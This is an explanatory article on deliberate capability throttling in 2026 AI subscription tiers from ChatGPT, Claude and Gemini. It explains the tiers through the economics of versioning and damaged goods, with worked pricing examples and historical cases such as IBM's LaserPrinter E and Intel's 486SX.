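# Deliberate capability throttling in AI product tiers and its effects on safety

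## How AI services are divided into tiers and where capability can be limited

Capability throttling means knowingly serving customers a weaker configuration of an AI system than the vendor could serve from the same system. A configuration is a trained model and everything the vendor sets around it in a product, including its instructions, tools, filters, and how much computing it may do before it answers. Tiers are versions of a service that differ in price, in who may use them, or both. OpenAI sells ChatGPT in tiers, as Anthropic does with Claude and Google with Gemini. Some differences between tiers come from throttling, but many do not.

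Buyers have an interest in knowing whether a vendor has deliberately held a product back. This also matters for AI safety, because outside researchers can often test a model only through one of its products. If the vendor has held that product back, the test can make the model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

### How an AI service works

A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training and then stay fixed. Running those weights to produce an answer is called inference. Models process and generate text in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word, and vendors charge software developers by the token. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once, including the question, any attached files and the answer.

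Current models can also reason in writing before they answer, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how much they do this. Higher effort uses more tokens, takes longer and costs more, but it usually produces better work on hard problems.

An AI product combines a model with other components. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the vendor puts before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. Classifiers are separate AI systems that screen requests or answers for particular topics or kinds of misuse. Routing automatically selects which model, or which level of effort, handles a request. A fallback occurs when a classifier flags a request and the product has a weaker model answer it. Developers can skip the chat app and connect their own software to the model through an API (application programming interface), where they write their own instructions and choose the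 level of effort.

### The plans on sale in late 2026

The table below shows the personal plans and what each gives its users in the ordinary chat app. The information on models comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* and Google's *Get more out of Gemini*. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* is the source for the $500 plan, which was new in autumn 2026. Claude's prices and the cheaper ChatGPT prices come from *Claude Pricing* (2026) and *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)* (2026), both published by AI Toolbox, a maker of browser extensions.

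| Monthly price | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Free: GPT-5.6 Luna | Free: no Fable models | Free: model chosen automatically |
| $5 to $8 | Go: GPT-5.6 Luna | none | AI Plus: Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
| About $20 | Plus: GPT-6 Sol, up to High effort | Pro: Fable only for extra payment | AI Pro: adds Gemini 4 Neon |
| About $100 | Pro 100: adds Extra High effort and GPT-6 Pro | Max: Fable for up to half the weekly allowance | AI Ultra: adds Gemini 4 Carbon, 5 times AI Pro's usage |
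| About $200 | Pro 200: more usage | Ultra: twice Max's weekly usage | AI Ultra: 20 times AI Pro's usage |
| $500 | Pro 500: adds Ultrafast mode | none | none |

The best model available on a plan can depend on which product the customer uses. OpenAI's Plus subscribers cannot pick GPT-6 Astra, the model behind GPT-6 Pro, in ordinary chat, but they can use it in Codex, the company's coding tool. Free users get Luna in chat and the stronger GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex. Google gives AI Pro subscribers Gemini 4 Carbon in its search engine but not in the Gemini app.

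Context length and speed also vary by tier. In September 2026, according to AI Toolbox, OpenAI gave its quick-answering models a context window of 27,000 tokens on Free, 54,000 on Go and Plus, and 128,000 on Pro, and gave reasoning models on the paid plans 256,000 to 400,000. Among the Pro plans, only the $500 one includes Ultrafast mode, which uses up a subscriber's allowance at eight times the standard rate. Allowances are now hard to express as a number of messages. Google measures usage by the complexity of the prompt, the features in use and the length of the chat, and refills the allowance every five hours until the user reaches a weekly limit.

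The topics an AI service permits depend more on who the customer is than on price. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it diverted most questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model. It also sold Fable 5's underlying model to a small group of vetted organisations as Claude Mythos 5, at the same price per token but with some of those safeguards lifted.

Unlike consumer plans, OpenAI's paid developer tiers limit how much customers can use a model rather than which model they get. The three tiers, Build, Launch and Grow, allow one million, four million and 40 million tokens per minute respectively. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens for both of its featured models. Developers choose the effort level themselves, from low to max for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. They also choose the speed, since OpenAI charges half price for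 work that can wait and double for its fast mode. Google's coding platform, Antigravity, ties the model to the subscription, as consumer plans do. AI Pro includes Neon, and Ultra includes Carbon.

### Four places where a vendor can limit capability

A vendor can weaken a tier through the model's weights, the computation spent on each answer, the system around the model, or access to the model. A limit that saves the vendor no money needs some other explanation. If the vendor could lift a limit quickly, for example by changing one setting, the product's current weakness is poor evidence of how capable it will be later.

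A vendor can limit capability through the model's weights, most thoroughly by serving a different model. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026), Luna is the smallest model in the GPT-5.6 family and the only one that free accounts can use in chat. OpenAI charges API customers $0.20 per million input tokens for Luna and $4 for the larger Sol. This twentyfold price gap may not match the gap in OpenAI's costs, but it very likely reflects a real saving, because a smaller model needs less computing per token. A vendor can also weaken a model without shrinking it, by training it further to refuse some class of requests or to handle them badly. This adds the expense of training and saves nothing per answer.

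Limits in the weights are the hardest to lift. No setting turns Luna into Sol, and undoing a round of training takes more training or a saved copy of the earlier weights. But the vendor can quickly move customers to a better model it already has if it owns enough chips to run that model for all of them.

**Computation per answer.** A vendor can keep a model's weights the same and use less computation for each answer. The effect can be large. OpenAI reports in a guide for developers that Luna and Terra, when given more computation at answer time, can often perform similarly to GPT-5.4, an earlier and larger model. Less computation can sometimes improve the work. The same guide quotes a research lead at the data company Hex, who says the team got its best results from GPT-5.6 at low effort because the model stopped following bad leads.

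A vendor can also limit capability less visibly by lowering numerical precision, which means rounding the model's weights to fewer digits. This reduces the memory and time that each answer takes. It also lowers quality, often only slightly, but more as the rounding gets coarser. None of the three companies' plan menus lists numerical precision. A shorter context window also saves money, because memory and computation both grow with the length of the text. Users may not notice this limit either. AI Toolbox reports that when a ChatGPT conversation outgrows its context window, the app usually drops the earliest messages from the model's input without warning.

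Speed belongs here too, although a slow answer may be word for word the same as a fast one. McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, work out why fast service costs more. Inference has two phases. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the whole question, and its raw computing power sets the pace. In the second, decode, it produces the answer token by token, and the pace depends on how quickly it can fetch data from memory. Vendors put many customers' requests through the decode phase together, in a batch. If a chip costs *c* per second and a batch of *B* requests takes *L* seconds, each request costs

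*c* × *L* / *B*.

A bigger batch of requests takes longer to process, because the requests compete for memory, but up to a point the cost per request falls. If doubling the batch size makes processing take 50 percent longer, every customer waits 50 percent longer and each answer costs a quarter less to produce. A slow tier that works this way is cheaper to provide, so it isn't what economists call a damaged good, which is a version that a seller makes worse without saving anything.

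Vendors can lift most of these limits immediately. Effort and context length are settings, and restoring full precision means loading another copy of the weights. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude had become worse at programming, and Anthropic confirmed that it had changed the default reasoning level in Claude Code, its coding tool. Axios reported in *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* that the head of Claude Code had already pointed out that anyone could change the level back in a menu. Raising it for every user is harder because the vendor has to find the extra computing power.

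A vendor can limit capability through the system around the model. It can use a system prompt to tell the model to keep its answers short or to decline certain work. With steering, the vendor alters the model's internal signals during inference to push it toward or away from some behaviour. The other methods are classifiers, routing and fallback.

These methods sometimes save money, but often cost more than they save. Short answers are cheaper, but the instructions themselves use tokens, and OpenAI's *Pricing* lists them among the things that reduce the window left for the user. Each classifier is another model to run. Routing can cut costs by sending easy questions to a small model, but it can also raise them by adding reasoning. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* describes a setting under which ChatGPT does this automatically while the user has the quick Instant mode selected.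 Anthropic reported at launch that the fallback in Fable 5 occurred in fewer than 5 percent of sessions and that the product informed users each time. Anthropic may save money by answering these few sessions with an older model, but it also has to pay for the screening.

None of these limits change the model's weights, so the vendor can remove them immediately, for everyone or for one customer. The clearest example is Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with some of the classifiers removed.

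**Access.** Finally, a vendor can leave the model unchanged and restrict who can use it or how much. Usage caps save the computing that customers would otherwise have used. They can also reduce the quality of the service. When a subscriber to the $200 ChatGPT plan uses up the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, OpenAI automatically switches the conversation to GPT-5.6 at Medium effort. Vetting customers, by contrast, costs the vendor money in staff time and in lost sales to people who do not pass.

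Removing a model from a plan is the most direct of these measures, and Anthropic tried or announced most versions of it with Fable 5 within six weeks. At launch, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its Pro, Max and Team plans, but announced that it would remove the model on June 23 and charge for it separately, and promised to restore it once capacity allowed. Fable 5 stayed in the plans at no extra charge until July 19. From July 20, Max subscribers could use half of their allowance on it, while Pro subscribers got a one-time $100 credit and then paid by use. General limits fell by a third the same day, when a period of bonus usage ended, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison interpreted the original plan as a response to scarce computing capacity and its partial reversal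 as a response to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol.

A provider can restore a user's access with one change to the account, but it often has to wait until it has enough chips. In April 2026, Google warned Gemini users that limits might change without notice and that people without a Pro or Ultra plan might be affected first when capacity ran short.

### Throttling, underlying capability and deployed capability

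These practices count as throttling only if the vendor knows it is serving something weaker and the same system could provide the stronger version. The first condition excludes faults that nobody has noticed. Giving free users Luna instead of Sol is not throttling, because no configuration can turn Luna's weights into Sol's. Cutting Luna's context window is throttling, and so is the Fable 5 fallback, since Fable 5 was available to answer. Message caps are a borderline case, because answer quality doesn't drop before the user reaches the cap, but a job that needs a thousand answers may be impossible to finish.

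The definition of throttling does not depend on the vendor's motive. A vendor is throttling whether it lowers a model's effort to save electricity, blocks questions about viruses to prevent harm, or limits capability to sell a more expensive plan.

Throttling creates a gap between a model's underlying capability and its deployed capability, though the word "capability" is often used for both. Underlying capability is what the model can do when its limits are removed and testers try hard to get its best performance. Deployed capability is what users of a given tier get in practice.

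Luna accepts much less text on the free plan than through the API. Suppose a student works through a 150,000-word novel, about 200,000 tokens, in one conversation on the free plan, and then asks how the last chapter relates to the first. The free plan's context window holds 27,000 tokens, or about 20,000 words, so it no longer includes the first chapter and Luna cannot answer from the text. Through the API, the same model accepts up to 922,000 tokens of input, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna*. A developer can therefore submit the whole novel with the question, and reading it costs about four cents. A reviewer who had tried only the free app might wrongly conclude that the model itself cannot handle a book.

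A model can accept a long text and still use it poorly, so only a test would show how well Luna would answer. Using the API doesn't remove every limit. OpenAI trains some protections into the GPT-5.6 models themselves, and a developer who leaves the effort setting low won't see the model's full capability.

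## When a seller gains by making a product worse

Sellers sometimes work, and even spend money, to make a product worse. Economists explain that most sellers have some customers who would pay far more than others, but usually can't tell which ones. With a single price, they either lose customers who would pay little or undercharge those who would pay a lot. Adding a worse version at a low price can bring in the first group, as long as it is bad enough that the second group doesn't want it. Economists call this versioning. It includes selling damaged goods, which are versions made worse without saving the seller any money.

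### Railway carriages, printers and chips

Jules Dupuit, a French engineer, described the practice in 1849. Third-class railway carriages in France had no roofs, and passengers sat on bare wooden benches. Dupuit thought the companies did this to keep passengers who could afford second class out of third, not to save the few thousand francs that a roof would cost. He wrote that a company treats the poor this way "not because it wants to hurt them, but to frighten the rich" (quoted in English in Varian 1997, *Versioning Information Goods*). Ekelund (2000) credits Dupuit with discovering the theory of price discrimination, the practice of charging customers different prices for reasons other than cost.

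IBM's intent was easier to infer than that of the railway companies Dupuit described. In the late 1980s, IBM sold a LaserPrinter that printed ten pages a minute and cost $2,395. In 1990 it added the LaserPrinter E, which cost $1,495 and printed at half the speed. Davies explains in *Product sabotage* that the cheaper machine was the original printer with extra microchips to slow it down. PC Magazine found that the two printers were otherwise identical, according to the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017). The LaserPrinter E is one of the examples in Deneckere and McAfee's *Damaged Goods* (1996), the paper that gave the practice its name.

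Intel's 486SX processor is another well-known case, but its history is more complicated. Intel began shipping the 486DX in volume in late 1989 and released the cheaper SX in mid-1991. The DX had a floating-point unit, a circuit that speeds up arithmetic with decimals, and the SX had no working one. According to a rumour, Intel made the SX from DX chips whose floating-point units were defective, which would mean it was salvaging faulty chips rather than disabling working ones. OS/2 Museum's *Lies, Damn Lies, and Wikipedia* gives a good reason to doubt this. Intel sold no SX chips for about the first eighteen months of DX shipments, when defects should have been most common.

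A commenter below that article, who claims to have been Intel's product engineer for the first two versions of the SX, gives a different account. According to the commenter, few chips were coming out faulty, and Intel switched the unit off with a wire inside the chip's package without ever testing whether the unit worked. The company wanted a cheap product to sell against its rival AMD without cutting the price of its flagship. One person's recollection is weak evidence, but it fits the dates, and early SX chips were the same size as the DX. Intel later removed the unit altogether, which made the SX smaller and presumably cheaper to make. The SX was then no longer a damaged good, although a customer would have noticed no difference.

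Services are harder to inspect. Consultants had told the economist Preston McAfee that FedEx held back its second-day packages so that customers who needed speed would pay for next-day delivery. In March 2006 he sent packages from Pasadena to four destinations, using both services at the same time. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) reports that three of the four second-day packages sat in a Los Angeles depot for a day and then travelled as fast as the express ones. He concluded that FedEx might sometimes be lowering the quality of the cheaper service. Four packages are too few to confirm this, and a depot might also delay a package because its planes are full.

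A software seller can make a product worse just by switching something off. Wolfram Research once sold students a version of its mathematics program, Mathematica, that ran much more slowly because it didn't use the computer's floating-point processor. Students paid a little over $100 and professionals more than $500. Microsoft charged about $260 for a version of Windows NT that accepted ten connections at a time, and $730 or more for one that accepted hundreds. Varian cites an analysis by O'Reilly Software that found the two were essentially the same program. He advised sellers to design a product for the most demanding customers first and then remove features.

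### Setting the two prices

Suppose a seller has ten high buyers, who value its product at $100 each, and ten low buyers, who value it at $40 each. Copies cost nothing to make. If the seller offers one version at one price, it can charge $100 and earn $1,000 from the high buyers alone, or charge $40 and earn $800 from all twenty buyers. It therefore charges $100, which is more than the low buyers will pay.

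Now suppose the seller can damage some copies. A damaged copy is worth $30 to a high buyer and $25 to a low buyer. The seller can charge $25 for it and sell to all ten low buyers, but it can no longer charge $100 for the full version. A high buyer would gain nothing at that price but would come out $5 ahead with the damaged copy. Economists call this difference between value and price the buyer's surplus. To keep high buyers on the full version, the seller has to leave them at least $5 of surplus, so it charges $95.

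In this case (case A), profit is now 10 × $95 + 10 × $25 = $1,200. The seller gave up $50 in discounts to the high buyers and gained $250 from customers it used to ignore.

The damage lets the seller offer a cheap version without losing high buyers to it. If the seller offered low buyers an undamaged copy at $40, the high buyers would take that offer too, each gaining $60, and profit would fall to $800. To prevent this, a seller can cut the price of the expensive version or make the cheap version less attractive to high buyers. Most sellers of damaged goods do some of both.

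### McAfee's condition

Real customers rarely fall into two groups. McAfee worked out when selling a damaged version raises profit for a seller facing a range of buyers, each of whom wants at most one copy. Let *v* be a buyer's value for the full product and λ(*v*) their value for the damaged one. Both versions cost *c* to supply. McAfee assumes that λ(*v*) rises with *v*, but more slowly, so buyers with a higher *v* would pay more for either version and more for the upgrade. He also assumes that marginal revenue, the extra income from selling one more copy, falls as sales grow.

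Start with a seller that offers only the full product, at price *p*. Let *F*(*v*) be the share of buyers whose value is below *v*, and let *f*(*v*) measure how thickly buyers are bunched around *v*. Everyone with a value of at least *p* buys, so profit per potential customer is

(*p* − *c*) × (1 − *F*(*p*)).

If the seller raises its price by a tiny amount ε, it earns ε more from each remaining buyer and loses about *f*(*p*) × ε buyers, each of whom was worth *p* − *c* to it. At the best price the gain and the loss are equal:

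1 − *F*(*p*) = *f*(*p*) × (*p* − *c*).

Next, let the seller add a damaged version, priced so that it just attracts buyers whose value is ε below *p*. These people were buying nothing. There are about *f*(*p*) × ε of them, and each brings in roughly λ(*p*) − *c*. The gain is therefore

*f*(*p*) × ε × (λ(*p*) − *c*).

The new version also tempts existing customers. Someone with a value of exactly *p* gets no surplus from the full product, but would get a little from the damaged one, because the seller has priced it for a slightly less keen buyer. That surplus is λ′(*p*) × ε, where λ′(*p*) is the rate at which λ rises. To hold this customer the seller must cut the price of the full product by the same amount, and everyone who buys the full product gets the cut. It costs

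λ′(*p*) × ε × (1 − *F*(*p*)).

Damage pays if the gain is larger than the cost. Substituting *f*(*p*) × (*p* − *c*) for 1 − *F*(*p*), and cancelling *f*(*p*) and ε from both sides, leaves

λ(*p*) − *c* > λ′(*p*) × (*p* − *c*).

This inequality holds exactly when the ratio

(λ(*v*) − *c*) / (*v* − *c*)

is falling as *v* passes through the monopoly price *p*. (The slope of the ratio has the same sign as λ′(*v*) × (*v* − *c*) − (λ(*v*) − *c*).) McAfee also proved the other direction. If the ratio never falls, at any value for which the damaged version is worth at least its cost, the seller does best with a single version.

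The ratio measures how much of the product's value, net of cost, survives the damage. If it falls as buyers become keener, the damage hurts keen buyers proportionally more than lukewarm ones. The mix of buyers affects the condition only by helping to determine *p*. To decide whether to damage a product, a seller therefore needs to know its current best price and how much the damage matters to buyers who value the product at about that price.

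Anderson and Dana (2009), in *When Is Price Discrimination Profitable?*, reached a more general version of the same result. They found that selling several versions is profitable if an upgrade increases surplus, which is what buyers would pay minus the cost of supply, by a larger percentage for buyers who are willing to pay more. In case A, the upgrade raises the product's value by 60 percent for a low buyer, from $25 to $40, and by 233 percent for a high buyer, from $30 to $100.

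*When Is Versioning Optimal for Information Goods?* offers sellers a rule that may be easier to apply, for products whose cost per copy doesn't depend on quality. The seller compares the market share each version would win if it were offered alone, and adding the lower version pays if its share would be larger. In case A, the full version alone sells best to ten people at $100, and the damaged version alone sells best to all twenty at $25, so adding the damaged version pays.

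### Which kinds of damage pay

Damaging a product never raises profit if the damaged version is worth the same fraction of the full one to every buyer, because the ratio is flat when there is no cost per copy and rises when there is one. Case C is an example with the same twenty buyers. High buyers value the two versions at $100 and $50, and low buyers at $40 and $20. The seller can charge low buyers $20 for a damaged copy, but a high buyer would gain $30 by choosing that copy, so the seller has to cut the price of the full version to $70. Profit is $700 + $200 = $900, less than the $1,000 the seller can earn from the full version alone.

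The figure of $900 lies exactly halfway between $1,000 and $800, the profits from selling only the full version at $100 and at $40. That is no accident. If the damaged version is worth a share β of the full one to everyone, and copies are free, the profit from selling both is

(1 − β) × (profit at the high single price) + β × (profit at the low single price).

An average of two numbers can't be larger than the bigger of them, so the seller may as well pick the better single price and leave the product unchanged.

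Damage that lowers every buyer's value by the same dollar amount also fails, because it removes a larger share of the product's value for the low buyers, whom the cheap version is meant to attract. With two separate groups of buyers, as in these examples, even a falling ratio may not be enough. If high buyers in case A valued the damaged version at $58 instead of $30, it would keep 58 percent of the full version's value for them and 62.5 percent for the low buyers, so the ratio would still fall. But the seller would have to cut the full version's price to $67, and total profit would be only $920.

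The seller gains most by removing only features that only high buyers care about. If a damaged copy were still worth the full $40 to low buyers and no more than $40 to high buyers, the seller could charge $40 for it and $100 for the undamaged version. It would earn $1,400, as much as if it knew the most each customer would pay.

Airlines came close to making a product worse for profit when they sold cheap tickets only to people who stayed over a Saturday night. Varian (2018), in *Differential pricing and welfare*, imagines fifty business travellers who would pay $500 for a flight and fifty tourists who would pay $200. A single fare earns at most $25,000. If tourists don't mind the Saturday stay, and business travellers would pay more than $300 to avoid it, the airline can charge $500 and $200 and earn $35,000. If business travellers would pay only $250 to avoid the Saturday stay, some might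 buy the tourist fare, so the airline cuts the unrestricted fare to $440 and earns $32,000.

McAfee's own examples are mixed evidence that the condition predicts what companies do. Windows XP fits because the Home edition left out features such as remote control of other people's computers, which matter to large companies but hardly at all to households. Office 2003 doesn't fit, because its standard edition kept the spreadsheet and presentation programs, which are mostly for work, and left out Publisher, which families might use for school notices. McAfee admitted that his theory was not much help in understanding that product line.

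Sony's minidiscs fit the theory even worse. Sony sold 60-minute and 74-minute discs that differed only in software instructions blocking part of the shorter one. McAfee (2006), in *£ecture$ on Pri¢ing*, reasons that people would value discs roughly in proportion to their length, so the damage was probably unprofitable. He may be right, but he has no data on what the discs were worth to buyers, and their value may not have been proportional to length. Somebody who wants to record a 70-minute album gets much less than six-sevenths of the benefit from a disc that stops after an hour. Outsiders rarely know λ(*v*), and if they can guess at it freely enough, they can make the theory fit almost any pair of products.

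### When better quality costs more

According to McAfee, Michael Mussa and Sherwin Rosen's *Monopoly and Product Quality* (1978) was the first formal study of a seller that can offer several qualities. Mussa and Rosen assumed that everyone values a lower quality at a fixed proportion of a higher one. Under that assumption, selling a damaged good never increases profit. But their seller could have a different reason to offer lower quality, because in their model better quality costs more to produce.

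Suppose that adding one unit of quality to the cheap version would cost $3 per copy. A low buyer would pay $5 more for it, so it would create $2 of value. A high buyer using the cheap version would value the improvement at $9. If the seller made the improvement and raised the cheap version's price by $5, that version would become $4 more attractive to high buyers, and the seller would have to cut the price of the expensive version by $4 to keep them from switching. With equal numbers of each kind of buyer, the seller would lose $4 for every $2 it gained, so it withholds the improvement even though low buyers would pay more than it costs.

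This is undersupplied quality, because the seller saves less by leaving the improvement out than the improvement was worth to the people who would have got it. In the two-group model in McAfee's lectures, the seller raises quality for high buyers until further improvement isn't worth its cost, but stops short of that point for low buyers. It stops improving the cheap version when a low buyer's value for one more unit of quality equals the unit's cost plus the discount that high buyers would then need to keep choosing the expensive version.

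Leaving the roofs off the carriages Dupuit described saved the railway a few thousand francs, so by a strict definition they weren't damaged goods, even if he was right about the motive. The distinction matters for any product whose quality depends on an expensive input, such as computation in an AI service. Anderson and Dana's test works whether or not the lower version costs less to supply, because it subtracts each version's own cost. If everybody values the lower version at half as much as the full one, offering both can increase profit only if the lower version costs less than half as much to supply.

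### Who gains and who loses

Damaging a product is sometimes pure waste, but in case A no one loses. The seller earns $200 more, each high buyer pays $5 less, and ten low buyers who previously got nothing now get a product at a price equal to what it is worth to them. Total value, meaning what all the purchases are worth to their buyers, rises from $1,000 to $1,250. Economists call a change that helps someone and harms nobody a Pareto improvement. Deneckere and McAfee found that damaged goods can produce one.

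Case B has the same tastes as case A but twenty low buyers instead of ten. If the seller offers only the full version, its best price is now $40, because thirty sales at $40 make $1,200, while ten at $100 make $1,000. Everybody gets the full product. Once the seller can damage some copies, it charges $95 for the full version and $25 for the damaged one, as before, and earns $950 + $500 = $1,450. The high buyers now pay $95 instead of $40 for the same product, while the low buyers pay $25 instead of $40 but get a worse one. Total value falls from $1,800 to $1,500.

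| | Profit, one version | Profit, two versions | Total value, one version | Total value, two versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: ten low buyers | $1,000 | $1,200 | $1,000 | $1,250 |
| Case B: twenty low buyers | $1,200 | $1,450 | $1,800 | $1,500 |
| Case C: damaged copy worth half to everyone | $1,000 | $900 | $1,000 | $1,200 |

The high buyers in case B lose $550, and the seller gains only $250 of it. The other $300 is lost because twenty people now have a $25 product instead of a $40 one. Those twenty are no worse off by the usual measure, because they still pay exactly what the product is worth to them. The high buyers, Dupuit's frightened rich, therefore bear the whole loss in this example. This result depends on the low buyers all being alike. A customer who valued the full version at $50 and used to get it for $40 could easily lose as well.

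In Case C, a damaged version would raise total value by $200, but the seller won't offer one because the discounts to high buyers would cost it too much. So sellers seeking profit sometimes damage a product when this leaves people worse off, and sometimes choose not to when it would help them.

A small change in the mix of customers can determine whether damaging the product raises or lowers total value. With the tastes in cases A and B and ten high buyers, damage is profitable if there are between three and 36 low buyers. With three to 14 low buyers, the seller would otherwise ignore them, and damage raises total value. With 16 to 36, the seller would otherwise have sold them the full product, and damage lowers total value. With 37 or more, the seller sells everyone the full version at $40.

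Shapiro and Varian (1998), in *Policy*, make the same point with a gossip newsletter sold on Wednesday or, for less money, on Friday. With 100 impatient readers and 1,000 patient ones, the delay raises the publisher's revenue from $6,600 to $7,000 but takes $1 of value from each patient reader, leaving readers and publisher worse off in total. With 1,000 impatient readers and 100 patient ones, revenue rises from $20,000 to $20,500 and nobody loses. If the newsletter cost $20,100 to write, the publisher could cover that cost only by selling both versions. This matters for products such as software, which are expensive to create and cheap to copy.

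Their test is whether the cheap version serves people who would otherwise have gone without. It's a sensible first question, but a damaged version can pass this test and still lower total value. If case B had one more customer, who valued the full version at $30 and the damaged one at $25, that person would buy nothing at a single price of $40 but would buy a damaged copy if there were two versions. Sales would rise from 30 to 31, yet total value would still fall from $1,800 to $1,525. Varian wrote in 1997 that price differences raise welfare whenever total output goes up. In his 2018 slides he claimed only that they may, which is right.

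McAfee's model with a continuous range of buyers gives a similar result. Whenever damaging the product is profitable, the seller serves more people in total. But the same inequality that makes it profitable to attract new customers also makes it profitable to move some existing ones down to the damaged version. The effect on welfare depends on how many people are in each group and how much the damage hurts them.

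All of this depends on what the seller would have done if it couldn't damage the product, which nobody observes. Davies imagines a French law requiring roofs on every carriage. Second-class passengers might then have moved to third class, and the railway might have found neither class worth running. But in case B, a ban would have got everyone the full product at $40. A regulator would need to know which case applied, and the seller, which knows the most about its customers, has a strong incentive to claim it is case A.

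### What the theory takes for granted

**Market power.** The seller has to be able to charge more than cost without losing its customers. In case A, a rival with the same product could offer undamaged copies at $24 and take all twenty buyers. McAfee points out that a competitive market would supply only the good version when both cost the same to make. Sellers with a few imperfect rivals fall between monopoly and perfect competition, and the condition derived above doesn't cover them.

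The seller knows roughly what mix of customers it has but can't identify individuals, so it relies on customers to sort themselves by the version they choose. Stole (2007) distinguishes this from a situation in which a firm can observe the relevant differences between customers and set prices by them. If the seller in case A could recognise high buyers, it would charge them $100, charge everyone else $40, and give them all the full product. It would earn $1,400 without damaging any copies. Student discounts work this way. Better information about customers can therefore make damage unnecessary, although the high buyers would lose the $5 each that they gained because the seller couldn't identify them.

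People's valuations can also depend on the menu, although the theory treats them as fixed beforehand. Varian describes an experiment by Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky in which shoppers chose between an Emerson microwave oven at $109.99 and a Panasonic at $179.99, and 43 percent chose the Panasonic. When the researchers added a better Panasonic at $199.99, the share choosing the $179.99 model rose to 60 percent, apparently because it had become the compromise. A seller might therefore add a version mainly to change how shoppers value the others.

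A low price aimed at one kind of customer doesn't work if those customers can resell the product. The remedies in McAfee's lectures include non-transferable passenger tickets and warranties that lapse on resale. Brazil took a cruder approach when it began using ethanol as car fuel in the 1970s, adding a little petrol so that people wouldn't drink it.

When anyone can buy the damaged version, resale of single copies hurts the seller less, because buyers who value the product highly could have bought that version anyway. Combining copies can be a bigger problem, but an office gained nothing by buying two LaserPrinter Es, which printed as fast as one LaserPrinter but cost $2,990 rather than $2,395. Second-hand copies of the full version also compete with the damaged one.

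**The damage must be hard to repair.** In case A the two versions differ in price by $70. A high buyer who can undo the damage for less than that will buy the cheap version and fix it. Sharp sold two DVD players in America, and only the more expensive one could officially play European discs. The cheaper one could play them too, but the plastic cover of its remote control hid the necessary button. McAfee reports that enthusiasts cut a hole in the cover.

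Sharp's scheme could work even if a few customers undid the damage with a knife, because most had never heard of the trick or couldn't be bothered. A seller does better if it alone can undo the damage. Tesla sold some of its cars with a 75-kilowatt-hour battery that software limited to 60. In 2017, according to the University of Groningen, Tesla remotely lifted the limit for owners of those cars who had to evacuate in Florida.

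## Why an AI vendor might hold back a cheaper tier

Anyone with a knife could undo Sharp's damage to its DVD player, but AI subscribers can't undo a vendor's restrictions because the model runs on the vendor's computers. This makes it easy to sell different versions of an AI service. Copying a program like Windows costs almost nothing, whereas every AI answer uses computing time. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) estimates that a model performs two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter, or number in its weights. By that estimate, a model with a tenth of the parameters costs about a tenth as much to run.

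A cheap plan can be weaker just because its buyers wouldn't pay enough to cover the cost of a better model. Suppose a better model would cost the vendor $8 more per customer. If buyers would pay only $5 more for it, the vendor leaves it out, and the plan is cheaper to run. If they would pay $10 more and the vendor still leaves it out to protect sales of its more expensive plan, the vendor is undersupplying quality. If the vendor runs the better model but deliberately degrades its answers, the plan is a damaged good.

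Luna is very likely cheaper to run than Sol, so it isn't a damaged good. Whether its users get too little quality depends on how much they would pay for better quality, which outsiders don't know. Secretly instructing a model to make mistakes without shortening its answers would be a clear case of damage.

### Pricing a menu of AI plans

*The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) works out which plans would earn a vendor the most. The vendor is a monopolist that can't tell its customers apart. Customers use tokens to complete tasks, and each additional token improves the result by less than the one before but costs the vendor the same. Because reasoning uses tokens too, a plan with less reasoning effort counts as a lower-quality version.

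With two kinds of buyer, a share f_H values each unit of quality at w_H and a share f_L values it at the smaller amount w_L. As in McAfee's lectures, high buyers get the efficient quality, beyond which an improvement isn't worth its cost. Low buyers get the quality that would be efficient if they valued each unit at only

w_L − (f_H / f_L) × (w_H − w_L).

The subtracted term comes from the discount the vendor must give high buyers to keep them on the expensive plan. Each unit of quality added to the cheap plan makes it more attractive to high buyers, which raises the discount by w_H − w_L for each of them, and there are f_H / f_L high buyers for every low buyer.

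Suppose half the buyers value a unit of quality at $6 a month and half at $8, and that supplying quality *q* costs *q*²/2 dollars. The next unit then costs about *q* dollars, so the efficient quality is 6 for low buyers and 8 for high buyers. Under the rule, the vendor treats low buyers as if they valued a unit at 6 − 1 × (8 − 6) = $4, so it gives them quality 4 and charges them 6 × 4 = $24. A high buyer would gain 8 × 4 − 24 = $8 from that plan, so the vendor charges $56 for a top plan of quality 8, which is worth $64 to them. After costs of $8 and $32, the vendor earns $16 from a low buyer and $24 from a high one, or $20 on average.

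The table compares this with the vendor's other options.

| What the vendor does | Quality for low buyers | Low buyers pay | High buyers pay | Average profit per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells only the top plan | none | nothing | $64 | $16 |
| Sells everyone one plan of quality 6 | 6 | $36 | $36 | $18 |
| Sells two plans of efficient quality | 6 | $36 | $52 | $19 |
| Undersupplies the cheap plan | 4 | $24 | $56 | $20 |
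| Pays for quality 6 and spoils it to 4 | 4 | $24 | $56 | $15 |

Raising the cheap plan from 4 to 6 would earn the vendor $2 more from each low buyer but cost it $4 in discounts for each high buyer.

Holding back is profitable here because quality costs money to provide. When quality falls, both kinds of buyer lose the same fraction of the value they get, as in case C, where damage lowered profit. If the vendor could provide any quality up to 8 at no cost, it would sell quality 8 to everyone for $48, and cutting the cheap plan to quality 4 would lower its average profit to $40.

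The quality of the low plan also depends on the mix of customers. If one buyer in five is a high buyer, the vendor sets the low plan's quality at 5.5, close to the efficient 6. If three in four are high buyers, the adjusted value falls to zero and the vendor drops the low plan.

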